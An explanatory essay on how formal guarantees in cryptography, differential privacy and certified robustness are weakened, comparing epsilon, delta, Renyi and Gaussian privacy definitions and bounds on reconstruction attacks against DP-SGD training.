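# Matching the strength of formal guarantees to the threat in AI safety

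## What does a formal guarantee say, and how can it be weakened?

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a system keeps some property for every attacker, input or event in a stated class. Testing shows that a system survived the attacks someone tried, while a guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of, so long as they fall inside the class. Differential privacy, for example, protects the people whose records go into a statistic or a machine-learning model. Certified robustness shows that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. Machine unlearning removes a person's data from a model after training, and formal verification proves that a program or a neural network behaves as its designers specified. The strongest guarantees in these fields tend to be hard to achieve and are sometimes impossible, so people use weaker ones. Some of these protect almost as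 well, but others don't cover the attacker the guarantee was meant to stop.

Cryptographers worked out the method first. Rogaway recounts in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that before 1982, the only ground for trusting a scheme was that smart people had tried to break it and failed. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali then defined what an encryption scheme has to achieve, built one, and proved that it met the definition, assuming that certain computations are hard. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, give the general form of such a definition as "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The guarantee therefore covers only adversaries of that power and only that break. Kamara (2017), in *Encrypted Search*, warns that outsiders hear "provable security" and conclude that a scheme is secure, when the proof usually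 establishes security relative to one definition, one model of the adversary and one assumption.

### The parts of a guarantee

The first part is the property, and it is easy to get wrong. Katz and Lindell describe asking students to define secure encryption. A common first answer is that no attacker can find the secret key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted satisfies that definition. The next answer is that no attacker can recover the whole message, but a scheme could still reveal 90% of it, perhaps including the one salary figure in an otherwise standard contract. Forbidding the attacker to learn any single character is better, but the scheme could still leak whether the salary is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell settle on the definition that the attacker cannot compute any function of the message from the encrypted text. Robustness certificates need the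 same careful reading. They guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier that always gives the same answer would earn a certificate at every input.

A guarantee also specifies the class of attackers and what they see and know. Together with what the attacker wants, these make up the threat model. For example, one threat model assumes an eavesdropper who only collects encrypted messages, and a stronger one assumes an attacker who can also have messages of their choosing encrypted. Katz and Lindell allow a threat model to limit the attacker's abilities but never their strategy, because nobody can foresee strategies. *SoK* (Desfontaines and Pejó, 2019), a survey of variants of differential privacy, describes an attacker against differential privacy who has unlimited computing power and already knows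 every record except the one under attack. Where there is no attacker, as with a braking controller, the class consists of everything the surroundings might do.

A formal guarantee also includes two numbers. The first is the bound, which states how far the property holds or how much an attacker can gain. The second is the probability with which the guarantee is allowed to fail altogether. Strict guarantees make this probability zero or negligible.

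The last part is the set of assumptions linking the mathematics to the running system. Katz and Lindell give the standard example of how these can fail. Engineers put encryption schemes with valid security proofs onto smart cards, and attackers worked out the keys by measuring fluctuations in the cards' power consumption. Neither the definition nor the proof was wrong, but the attackers had information that the definition left out. One remedy is to add power measurements to the definition, and another is to shield the card so that the old definition applies again. Differential privacy has similar problems. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, lists "privacy hazards" that arise when people turn the mathematics into working software.

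In verification, the gap between a guarantee's assumptions and the real world is often wider. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe a verifier as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. They think that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant features of the environment, let alone all its possible behaviours. They propose looking for assumptions that the car can check while it drives, so that it can detect when the proof no longer applies.

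### What the strict forms look like

Pure ε-differential privacy (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) is the strict form in privacy. Take any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs of the mechanism $M$. Then

$$P[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D_2) \in S].$$

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. With ε = 5, that limit rises to about 148, although the definition is formally just as strict.

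A deterministic robustness certificate for an input $x$ and a radius $r$ proves that the classifier gives the same answer at every input within distance $r$ of $x$. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as one retrained from scratch without the deleted data. In verification, the strict form is a sound proof, which means that anything the verifier accepts meets the specification.

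### Why people relax guarantees

The strict version of a guarantee is sometimes impractical. *CS 127*, Barak's lecture notes on cryptography, begins with perfect secrecy, under which an eavesdropper learns nothing from an encrypted message, however much computing power she has. Perfect secrecy requires a secret key as long as the message, so sending a terabyte of data would first require delivering a terabyte of key. Practical schemes therefore use shorter keys of, say, 128 bits. A short program can break any such scheme by trying every key, but it needs 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take longer than the lifetime of the universe even with every computer on the planet at work.

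Barak therefore restricts the eavesdropper to computations that someone could carry out. She can still gain a tiny advantage by guessing a key at random, so the definition must allow for that too. In his final definition, an attacker limited to $2^t$ steps can tell which of two messages was sent with probability at most $1/2 + 2^{-t}$. The guarantee for ordinary encryption is thus weaker than perfect secrecy in two ways. It also depends on the unproven conjecture that such short-key schemes exist, which perfect secrecy did not need.

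People usually weaken privacy guarantees because strong ones reduce accuracy. Differential privacy works by adding random noise, and NIST scientist Gary Howarth notes that small groups stand out more and may need more noise. Pure differential privacy is already weaker than what Desfontaines and Pejó describe as "free lunch privacy", the extreme case in which an attacker cannot tell any two datasets apart, even two with nothing in common. A mechanism that satisfies free lunch privacy is close to useless, since its output can hardly depend on the data.

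Researchers also weaken guarantees to save computation. Cullen and colleagues explain that exact robustness methods push bounds through every layer of a network, which takes more time and memory as the model grows, so these methods usually need approximations at realistic sizes. Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes too much computation to be practical. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, describe how verification researchers often give up completeness, which means confirming a property whenever it is true, but keep soundness. The resulting tool sometimes fails to confirm a property that holds, but it never passes an unsafe system as safe.

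### Ways to weaken a guarantee

Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that a bicycle lock will withstand any tool for fifteen minutes. There are several ways to promise less.

- A looser number. The lock withstands any tool for five minutes. The counterpart in privacy is a larger epsilon, and in robustness a smaller radius.
- A permitted failure probability. The lock lasts fifteen minutes, except that one in ten thousand leaves the factory with a faulty bolt. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by running it on many noisy copies of an input, has this form, because the estimate behind the certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the user sets in advance.
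- A weaker attacker, with less knowledge, access or ambition. The lock withstands hand tools, and the guarantee is silent about angle grinders. Barak's restriction on the eavesdropper's computing power belongs here.
- A smaller unit or scope. The lock secures the frame, and a thief may have the wheels. Desfontaines and Pejó list privacy definitions that protect one attribute of a person's record in place of the whole record, and others that cover only the dataset an organisation actually holds in place of all possible datasets.
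- An average in place of a worst case. Locks of this model last fifteen minutes on average, and some of them open at once.

Researchers have combined these freely. Desfontaines and Pejó counted about 225 definitions derived from differential privacy and sorted them along seven dimensions. Certified unlearning, a commonly used combination, requires only that the model be provably close to a retrained one, so *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) treats it as approximate unlearning with a probabilistic guarantee.

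A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in its class. An average-case guarantee holds with high probability, or on average, over inputs drawn from some distribution, so its strength depends heavily on who controls the draw. In Barak's definition, the two messages and the eavesdropper's strategy can be anything. Only the key is random, and the defender draws it, so the attacker cannot make the unlucky cases more common. By contrast, a finding that a classifier resists tampering on 95% of a set of test photographs is an average over the photographs, and an attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one from the other 5%.

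A bound on an average can also hide a rare but severe failure. Kullback–Leibler privacy, one of the relaxations in the survey, bounds the mean of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how much likelier an output is under one dataset than under its neighbour. Suppose a mechanism has a loss of 20 in one run out of a thousand and almost none otherwise. Its mean loss is about 0.02, which looks excellent. But in the bad run, the output is nearly 500 million times likelier with a person's record than without it, so anyone who sees the output can be almost certain that the record was in the dataset.

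Epsilon can fall without any improvement in privacy, either because the analysis calculates the worst case more precisely or because it assumes a weaker attacker. Erlingsson (2019), in *That which we call private*, observes that several "relaxed" definitions of differential privacy keep the attacker at full strength and calculate the worst case more precisely. The calculated epsilon can drop by orders of magnitude while the mechanism and what it leaks stay the same. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) instead lowers epsilon by weakening the attacker. The usual analysis assumes an attacker who runs the best possible statistical test. If the attacker must first estimate some of the quantities that the test needs, epsilon for one mechanism falls from 0.95 to 0.37, with the same noise and the same small failure allowance. The 0.37 figure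 is correct only as long as no attacker knows more than the paper assumes.

### Attackers who exist and attackers who do not

No eavesdropper can perform 2¹²⁸ steps. Excluding such an attacker from the threat model makes everyday encryption possible and does not reduce security in practice, provided that no one finds a shortcut.

In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker submits encrypted messages of their own making and learns something about the decryptions. Cryptographers often considered a weakness to such attacks purely theoretical, because the textbook version assumes a device that returns the complete decrypted text. Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) showed that one bit per message is enough. Web servers running SSL 3.0, a protocol for secure connections, could inadvertently reveal that bit by returning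 an error whenever a decrypted message had the wrong format. By sending about a million such queries over a network, an attacker could decrypt a message recorded earlier.

The two omissions look alike on paper because each takes an ability away from the adversary. They differ only because of facts about servers and computers, which can change after the proof is written. This is a reason for caution even when a strong attacker seems far-fetched. Rogaway defends a standard definition for block ciphers (the components that scramble data in fixed-size chunks) although it gives the attacker unrealistic powers. Good ciphers seem to meet it anyway, and designers can build on it without studying each application. Katz and Lindell advise that a weaker notion of security may suffice for a given use and allow a more efficient scheme, but a few pages later they want definitions to suffice for all potential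 applications, because nobody knows where a piece of code will end up. These are compatible if the weaker notion is applied only to the use it was chosen for, which is hard to ensure when code is shared through software libraries.

### Guarantees that cannot be ranked

One guarantee is stronger than another if it implies the other. For example, *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) notes that differential privacy implies a deletion guarantee for any single record, because the model is already close to one trained without that record. In many pairs, neither guarantee implies the other, so one can be called weaker only with respect to a specified attacker.

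A computer stores a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose one certificate covers every change to the image of Euclidean length up to 0.5, and a second covers every change that moves no number by more than 1/255, a single step of brightness. Shifting every number by one step is a change of length about 1.5, so only the second certificate covers it. If a single number changes by 0.4, only the first applies. Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this by switching to a measure of distance that the defender did not certify. A slight rotation of the image would probably fall outside both certificates.

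Similarly, each of two privacy guarantees can be stronger than the other in some cases. Suppose one messaging company guarantees ε = 0.5 for each message, and another guarantees ε = 3 for everything a user has written. The first company's bound is much stronger for any single message. But for a user with twenty messages, the per-message bounds add up to 10 over the whole history, compared with 3 at the second company. A user who fears the exposure of one careless remark is better off with the first company, while a user whose illness comes up in all twenty messages is better off with the second. Katz and Lindell suggest preferring the simpler or better-studied of two cryptographic assumptions that nobody can rank, but that rule of thumb is not much help in choosing between these companies.

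## What is lost when the numbers in a privacy guarantee are loosened?

Randomized response, a survey method from 1965, was differentially private decades before anyone defined differential privacy. It is meant for questions that people may not want to answer truthfully, such as whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads she tells the truth, and on tails she flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. She therefore reports her true answer 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no. Epsilon is the natural logarithm of that ratio, here ln 3, or about 1.1. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, notes that this was enough protection for people to trust the method.

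In general, the respondent reports the truth with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, so at ε = ln 9 (about 2.2) she does so 90% of the time. An employer who thought there was a 50% chance that she had taken drugs would be 90% sure after seeing a yes, and one who started at 1% would be about 8% sure.

### What epsilon promises one person

Pure differential privacy extends this promise to any computation on a dataset. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, considers someone deciding whether to contribute her record. Whichever results she considers bad for her, contributing changes the probability of a bad result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose that without her record, there is a 2% chance that a published health study leads her insurer to raise her premium. With her record, the chance is at most 2.2% at ε = 0.1, but it could be as high as 18% at ε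 = ln 9. *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* (2014) applies the same reasoning to her expected cost, which increases by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ if she takes part.

The same factor limits what an attacker learns. The output can multiply the odds he gave to her record being in the data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, however much he already knows about everyone else. This limit is weak when ε is large. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Damien Desfontaines calculates that at ε = 7, an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion can end up more than 99% certain.

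### What delta allows

Pure differential privacy has no exceptions, which makes it expensive. The usual relaxation, called approximate or (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance δ (delta):

$$P[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta.$$

Setting δ = 0 gives the pure definition. When δ is positive, the chance of a bad result for the woman with the insurer can be multiplied by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ and then increased by up to δ.

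Delta is most useful when an organisation releases many statistics about the same people. Suppose a health agency publishes 1,000 statistics, each with ε = 0.01. Under the pure definition the epsilons add up to 10, which allows the attacker's odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. If the agency accepts δ = 10⁻⁵ and adds the same noise, a standard theorem that Mironov quotes gives a total ε of about 1.6, or a factor of 5. The total loss could come near 10 only if almost all of the 1,000 noisy results happened to favour the attacker, and δ covers the small chance that unusually many do.

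Unfortunately, δ can also cover something much worse. Consider a mechanism that goes through a database and publishes each record in full with probability δ. If two databases differ in one record, the results differ only when the mechanism publishes that record, so it satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy. An epsilon of zero looks like perfect privacy. But with a million records and a δ of one in a million, the probability that at least one record appears is

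$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, describes a variant that publishes a randomly chosen fraction δ of the records. With the same numbers, it exposes exactly one person every time. Desfontaines, in *Almost differential privacy*, describes another that returns the whole database with probability δ and the number 42 otherwise. In all three mechanisms, each person's risk of exposure is one in a million. δ limits only that individual risk, not how many people are exposed at once or how likely it is that anyone is exposed.

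The standard advice is therefore to choose δ much smaller than one divided by the number of people. In the first mechanism, δ = 10⁻⁹ reduces the chance of any exposure to 0.1%. Desfontaines finds a tiny δ acceptable because the lifetime risk of being struck by lightning is around one in 10,000 and an organisation might get hacked anyway. Mironov warns that a small δ rules out this disaster but not other kinds of leak.

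Nobody would deploy these three mechanisms, but some useful ones also fail all at once. Desfontaines gives the example of a survey that asks people their favourite colour and lets them type anything. If only one person writes "ultramarine", a published table with an ultramarine row proves that she took part, however noisy the count. The usual remedy is to add noise to every count and delete rows whose noisy count falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 5 and the noise that corresponds to ε = ln 3, her row survives about 0.6% of the time. Raising the threshold to 15 reduces that to about one in ten million, but also deletes more of the rare colours.

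Privacy definitions that set ε to zero and rely on δ alone fail completely, as Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) point out in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*. If changing one record shifts the probability of a result by at most δ, then changing all $n$ records shifts it by at most $n\delta$. The output therefore hardly depends on the data and is useless when δ is far below $1/n$, while a δ near $1/n$ permits the mechanism that publishes people's records. A positive ε avoids this problem, and Ganta and colleagues prove that (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a small enough δ still protects people from attackers with arbitrary outside knowledge.

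### Relaxations that limit rare losses

Canonne stresses that catastrophes such as publishing someone's record can't really happen with the standard techniques that use a positive δ, though the definition allows them. The most common technique adds Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve. Its privacy loss (the logarithm that ε limits) has no upper limit, so no pure ε applies. But very large losses are extremely rare, and the attacker always retains some doubt.

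The exact δ reflects both how often the privacy loss exceeds ε and by how much, though people often describe it as just the probability of exceeding ε. A slight excess adds little to δ, while a complete exposure counts in full. Desfontaines, in *The privacy loss random variable*, adds Gaussian noise with variance 3 to a count of blue-eyed people. The loss exceeds ln 3 in about 5.4% of runs, yet the mechanism satisfies the definition at ε = ln 3 with a δ of 1.1%. A δ of 1.1% might therefore mean frequent small excesses or one total exposure in about 90 runs.

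Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced, separates these cases by averaging over the random outputs. Writing $L$ for the privacy loss, it requires

$$E\left[e^{(\alpha-1)L}\right] \le e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon}$$

for a chosen order α greater than 1. A larger α gives more weight to bad outputs, and as α goes to infinity the definition becomes pure differential privacy. Desfontaines, in *Averaging risk*, explains why this excludes the mechanism that publishes records. Its loss is infinite with some positive probability, so the average is infinite too. Finite losses can still be large, but they must be rare. With α = 11 and ε = 1, for example, the loss exceeds 2 with probability at most 0.005%, and it exceeds 3 with probability at most two in a billion.

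The Rényi epsilon depends heavily on the choice of α. The mechanism in the previous section, which has a loss of 20 in one run out of a thousand, has a Rényi epsilon of only 0.02 in the limit as α approaches 1, but about 13 at α = 2.

In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) avoid choosing a single order α by imposing a limit at every order. Their zero-concentrated differential privacy has one parameter, ρ (rho), and the Rényi epsilon at order α may be at most ρα. The probability of a large privacy loss must then fall at least as fast as the tail of a bell curve. When one person can change a statistic by at most Δ, adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), and the ρ values of several releases add up.

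*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines privacy by how hard it is to tell two bell curves apart. A mechanism satisfies the definition with parameter μ (mu) if detecting a person's record is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number was drawn from, where both curves have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ apart. For Gaussian noise with μ = 1, the privacy loss has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and it exceeds 5.5 less than once in three million runs. A mechanism that can expose a record outright does not satisfy the definition for any finite μ.

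### The guarantee as a trade-off curve

The bell-curve task illustrates a more general way to read privacy guarantees. An attacker sees the output and decides whether Alice's record was in the data. He makes a false positive if he says it was when it wasn't, and a false negative if he says it wasn't when it was. If he demands stronger evidence before saying yes, he makes fewer false positives but more false negatives. The trade-off curve gives the lowest false-negative rate that any attack can achieve at each false-positive rate. Dong and colleagues propose using the whole curve as the privacy guarantee, which they call f-differential privacy.

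An (ε, δ) pair limits this curve with two straight lines. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) gives them as

$$\mathrm{FP} + e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FN} \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN} \ge 1-\delta,$$

where FP and FN are the two error rates. If the attacker makes both errors equally often, each rate must be at least $(1-\delta)/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

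*Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* uses the pair ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ to show how much a single (ε, δ) pair can leave out. The formula gives a minimum of about 12% for each of the attacker's two error rates, so an attacker could be right 88% of the time. Randomized response at ε = 2 is that weak, because it reports the truth 88% of the time. But the mechanism in the paper's example adds Gaussian noise. It satisfies infinitely many other (ε, δ) pairs, which together raise the minimum for both errors to about 40%. The best attack is therefore only slightly better than guessing, which has an error rate of 50%.

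The gap becomes very wide at larger epsilons. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) lists the μ that corresponds to common (ε, δ) pairs. From these values, one can calculate what share of people in a dataset an attacker could detect while wrongly identifying only 1% of people outside it as members.

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ for Gaussian noise | Most he could detect, given only the pair | Most he could detect, given Gaussian noise |
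|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 55% | 8% |
| 8 | 1.67 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 10 | 2.00 | over 99.9% | 37% |

DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for training neural networks privately, limits each example's influence on a training step and then adds Gaussian noise. Gomez and colleagues examined a published image classifier trained this way, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 10%, these two numbers alone would allow an attacker to detect nearly everyone in the training data, but the exact curve relating detections to false positives shows that the attacker can detect at most 61%.

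### Why epsilon 6 can be less private than epsilon 8

A Gaussian mechanism has a larger ε at a smaller δ, so two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. Gomez and colleagues compare a mechanism that has ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with one that has ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The first has μ = 1.31 and the second has μ = 1.26, so the second is more private despite its larger ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the second mechanism's ε would be about 5.7.

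This is an easy mistake to make, because researchers usually set δ according to the size of the dataset. In a position paper for a 2026 conference on secure machine learning, Gomez and colleagues therefore propose reporting μ instead of the pair. Software computes the mechanism's exact trade-off curve, then finds the smallest μ whose curve never shows more privacy than the exact one. This μ is always a valid bound, unlike the approximations often used in earlier work, which could make a mechanism look more private than it was. The software can also measure how much μ exaggerates the risk. For the image classifier, this error, which Gomez and colleagues call regret, is about 0.1%, compared with about 21% for the (ε, δ) pair.

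The proposal suits DP-SGD and other algorithms that combine many noisy steps, but not every mechanism. For randomized response, μ greatly overstates the risk at low false-positive rates, and for some other algorithms nobody has yet worked out the curve. A mechanism like the colour survey, which can reveal someone's participation outright, has no μ at all. For that survey, people most need to know δ. Where μ is unsuitable, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the curve or the tightest known bound.

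### Do large values of epsilon mean anything?

Researchers have never agreed on an upper limit for ε. *An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon* found that experimenters picked values from 0.01 to 7 with little justification. Some later deployments used values above 50.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that loosened numbers defeat the purpose of a formal guarantee, which was to remove the need to test each release for leaks. Small epsilons ruin the accuracy of most data releases, they say, and large ones guarantee almost nothing, so someone still has to run the tests. In their view, relaxations such as δ make this worse by adding a chance that even the weak guarantee fails. They also say that protection needs testing at any ε above zero, because only ε = 0 makes datasets perfectly indistinguishable. This last claim seems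 too strong, since ε = 0.1 still gives a proved limit of 11% on how much the attacker's odds can change.

Other critics doubt that there is a principled way to choose ε. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) calls the choice "unfalsifiable and indeterminate" because an attack can show that some ε is too large for one dataset and one attacker, but not for privacy in general. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which tries to explain the parameters to policymakers, concedes that some of them, δ in particular, lack simple interpretations. Muralidhar (2025), in *Understanding Differential Privacy*, argues that even a small ε may not prevent disclosure.

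Cyffers replies that the difficulty comes from privacy itself, so any honest measure of privacy would have it. The harm from a leak depends on who receives the information and for what purpose, and no single number can capture that. Machine-learning researchers still use accuracy as a measure, even though the accuracy needed varies by task. Cyffers also worries that complaints about ε push organisations towards methods with no proof behind them. He thinks the order of magnitude of ε and what the guarantee covers matter more than the exact value of ε.

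To show that a large ε can still protect people, Cyffers extends randomized response from two possible answers to 3,790, the number of available emoji. Reporting the true emoji 75% of the time requires an ε of about 9.3, while reporting a true yes or no 75% of the time requires only 1.1. The respondent can deny her answer equally well in both surveys, but the example is less reassuring because an attacker learns much more from the emoji survey, as the larger ε correctly reflects. If he had no idea what she would answer, her response raises his chance of guessing correctly from about 0.03% to 75% in the emoji survey, compared with 50% to 75% in the yes-or-no survey.

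Cyffers would also keep (ε, δ) as the common reporting format and use more precise definitions only for the intermediate calculations. Some looseness in the final conversion does no harm if only the order of magnitude matters. This is reasonable for telling an ε of 1 from an ε of 100, but many machine-learning results have an ε between 2 and 10. Over that range, the best attack on Gaussian noise goes from detecting 3% of people to detecting 37%, as the table shows.

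Much of the disagreement comes from treating ε as if it meant the same thing for every mechanism. At ε = 8, randomized response reports the truth more than 99.9% of the time, and the critics are right that such a guarantee is nearly worthless. By contrast, a typical run of the Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ multiplies the attacker's odds by about 4, which would raise a 10% suspicion to about 31%. The privacy loss exceeds 8 in only about four runs in 100,000. A large ε alone therefore guarantees very little, but someone who also knows the mechanism can often prove a much stronger guarantee. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, similarly find that existing ways of translating privacy parameters into concrete risks are too pessimistic and contradict one another.

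When even the best analysis gives a large ε, whether to accept it depends on the alternative. Desfontaines observes that organisations rarely respond by withholding the data. They tend to fall back on methods such as k-anonymity, which blurs details like age and postcode until each person shares them with at least k − 1 others. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer an improved version of k-anonymity, because the chance of identifying someone's record then stays below 1/k for any k. But they acknowledge that the protection can fail when two releases cover the same people. Ganta and colleagues illustrate this with two hospitals that each publish k-anonymous tables. The employer of a patient, Alice, knows her age and postcode and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in one table could be hers and six in the other, but AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups, so the employer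 can infer that she has it.

With differential privacy, a second release would have increased the total ε by a known amount. Desfontaines adds that if someone later finds an attack on a release with a large ε, the organisation can lower ε until the proof rules out the attack, whereas raising k from 20 to 30 may not help. He prefers a large bound on the privacy loss to no bound. That is a good argument for choosing differential privacy over k-anonymity, but it does not make ε = 50 a strong guarantee.

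## When is protection against a weaker attacker enough?

At ε = 8, pure differential privacy allows an attacker who starts with even odds to become 99.97% sure that someone's record was in the data. Attacks on real systems rarely come close to this. Desfontaines notes that differential privacy holds up surprisingly well against practical attacks even when ε is large, and that researchers don't fully understand why.

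One likely reason is that the proof covers an attacker hardly anyone will face. He knows every other record, has a copy of the record he is looking for, and sees every intermediate stage of the computation. He also needs to learn only whether that record was in the data. Real attackers usually lack some of these advantages. A guarantee that covers only weaker attackers could allow less noise and more accurate results, but it fails if an attacker has an advantage it assumed he lacked.

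### An attacker who wants the whole record

Membership inference is an attack that learns one bit: whether a person's data are in the dataset. It is harmful when the data come from a cancer clinic, because being in the dataset reveals the diagnosis. On a social network, everyone can see who has an account, so the harm would come from a reconstruction attack that recovers a private photo, which requires much more information.

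Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, defined a guarantee against reconstruction alone, called reconstruction robustness. Their attacker knows all the records $D_-$ except one, $Z$, and his beliefs about $Z$ form a probability distribution. A mechanism $M$ is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every attack $R$,

$$P\big[\ell(Z, R(M(D_- \cup \{Z\}))) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma,$$

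where ℓ measures the error of the reconstruction. In words, no attack comes within η of the secret record with probability above γ. Balle and colleagues regard the choice of ℓ and η as a policy question. If a photo shows a car, for example, an attacker may need only the licence plate and not care about the background.

Differential privacy implies this guarantee. Let κ (kappa) be the probability that the attacker's best guess succeeds before he sees any output. Then ε-differential privacy gives

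$$\gamma \le \kappa \cdot e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If we replace the secret record with an unrelated one before running the mechanism, the output contains no information about the secret, so the attack succeeds with probability at most κ. Putting the real record back can make any set of outputs at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, so it can raise the attacker's success probability by at most that factor.

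At ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret can recover it at most 0.3% of the time. But if the attacker has narrowed the secret down to ten equally likely candidates, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. A sharper formula for finite lists, which Balle and colleagues take from earlier work, gives a bound of 99.7% in this case. Cyffers's emoji survey reaches that formula's limit exactly, so no better bound can follow from ε alone.

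Even an enormous ε can be enough when records are large and the attacker knows almost nothing about them. Suppose a record consists of 784 numbers, as many as a small image has pixels, and the attacker knows only that it lies in a ball of radius 1. A blind guess lands within distance 0.5 of the record with probability at most $0.5^{784}$, or about $e^{-543}$. Even ε = 500 leaves the attacker practically no chance. However, any attacker would know more than this about a real photograph, since most points in the ball look like static.

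Balle and colleagues also prove a converse result that any mechanism sufficiently limiting exact reconstruction for every pair of candidate records must satisfy differential privacy. Guarding against reconstruction instead of membership inference therefore helps only if the attacker also knows little about the target, because the two attacks are equally easy once the attacker has only two candidates left.

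### Reconstruction attacks on private training

Most private neural networks are trained with DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error, and then changes the parameters slightly in that direction. DP-SGD modifies these steps.

1. Choose a random batch by including each training example with probability $q$.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to that length.
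3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate.
4. Move the model's parameters by a small multiple of the result.

After $T$ steps, the total is roughly $\varepsilon \approx q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}/\sigma$. With $q$ = 1%, $T$ = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 1.1. Software now calculates tighter values, but doubling the noise still roughly halves ε, and quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles it.

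Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, tested how large ε must be before reconstruction works. They attacked classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their attacker knew every training image except one.

In one version, the attacker saw only the finished model. He trained many models of his own, each with a different image in place of the missing one, and then trained another network to reconstruct the image from a model's parameters. This method recovered images from classifiers trained without privacy, but it failed against those trained with DP-SGD at any reasonable setting.

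In the other version, the attacker saw the noisy gradient from every step. He subtracted the gradients of the images he knew, which left the missing image's gradient plus noise, and searched for an image whose gradients matched. At large values of ε, this attack was better by orders of magnitude. It began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

These thresholds seem to allow a much larger ε, which would greatly improve accuracy. When Hayes and colleagues retrained the last layer of an existing network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62% at ε = 1 and 89% at ε = 10, compared with 94% without privacy.

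But the attacker in those experiments had no shortlist. Hayes and colleagues then gave him ten candidate images, including the missing one, so he only had to check which candidate's gradients fitted best. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On MNIST at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, he succeeded about 15% of the time when each training step used 1% of the data, and about 32% when each step used 99%. His advantage over guessing was about four times as large in the second case, even though ε and δ were the same. Hayes and colleagues also calculated that no attack could succeed more than about 20% of the time in the first case or 35% in the second, so the difference is not just a weakness of their method.

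Kulynych and colleagues explain such differences with the trade-off curve from the previous section, here called $f$. They prove that an attacker whose best blind guess succeeds with probability κ can do no better than the highest detection rate at a false-positive rate of κ:

$$\text{success} \le 1 - f(\kappa).$$

The same formula covers reconstruction, guessing one attribute of a person, and singling out the unknown person's record by a description. The table compares this formula with the limit from ε alone, using the previous section's Gaussian noise (ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵).

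| Equally likely candidates | Blind guess | Limit from pure ε = 8 alone | Limit for the Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 99.7% | 65% |
| 10,000 (a four-digit licence plate) | 0.01% | 23% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

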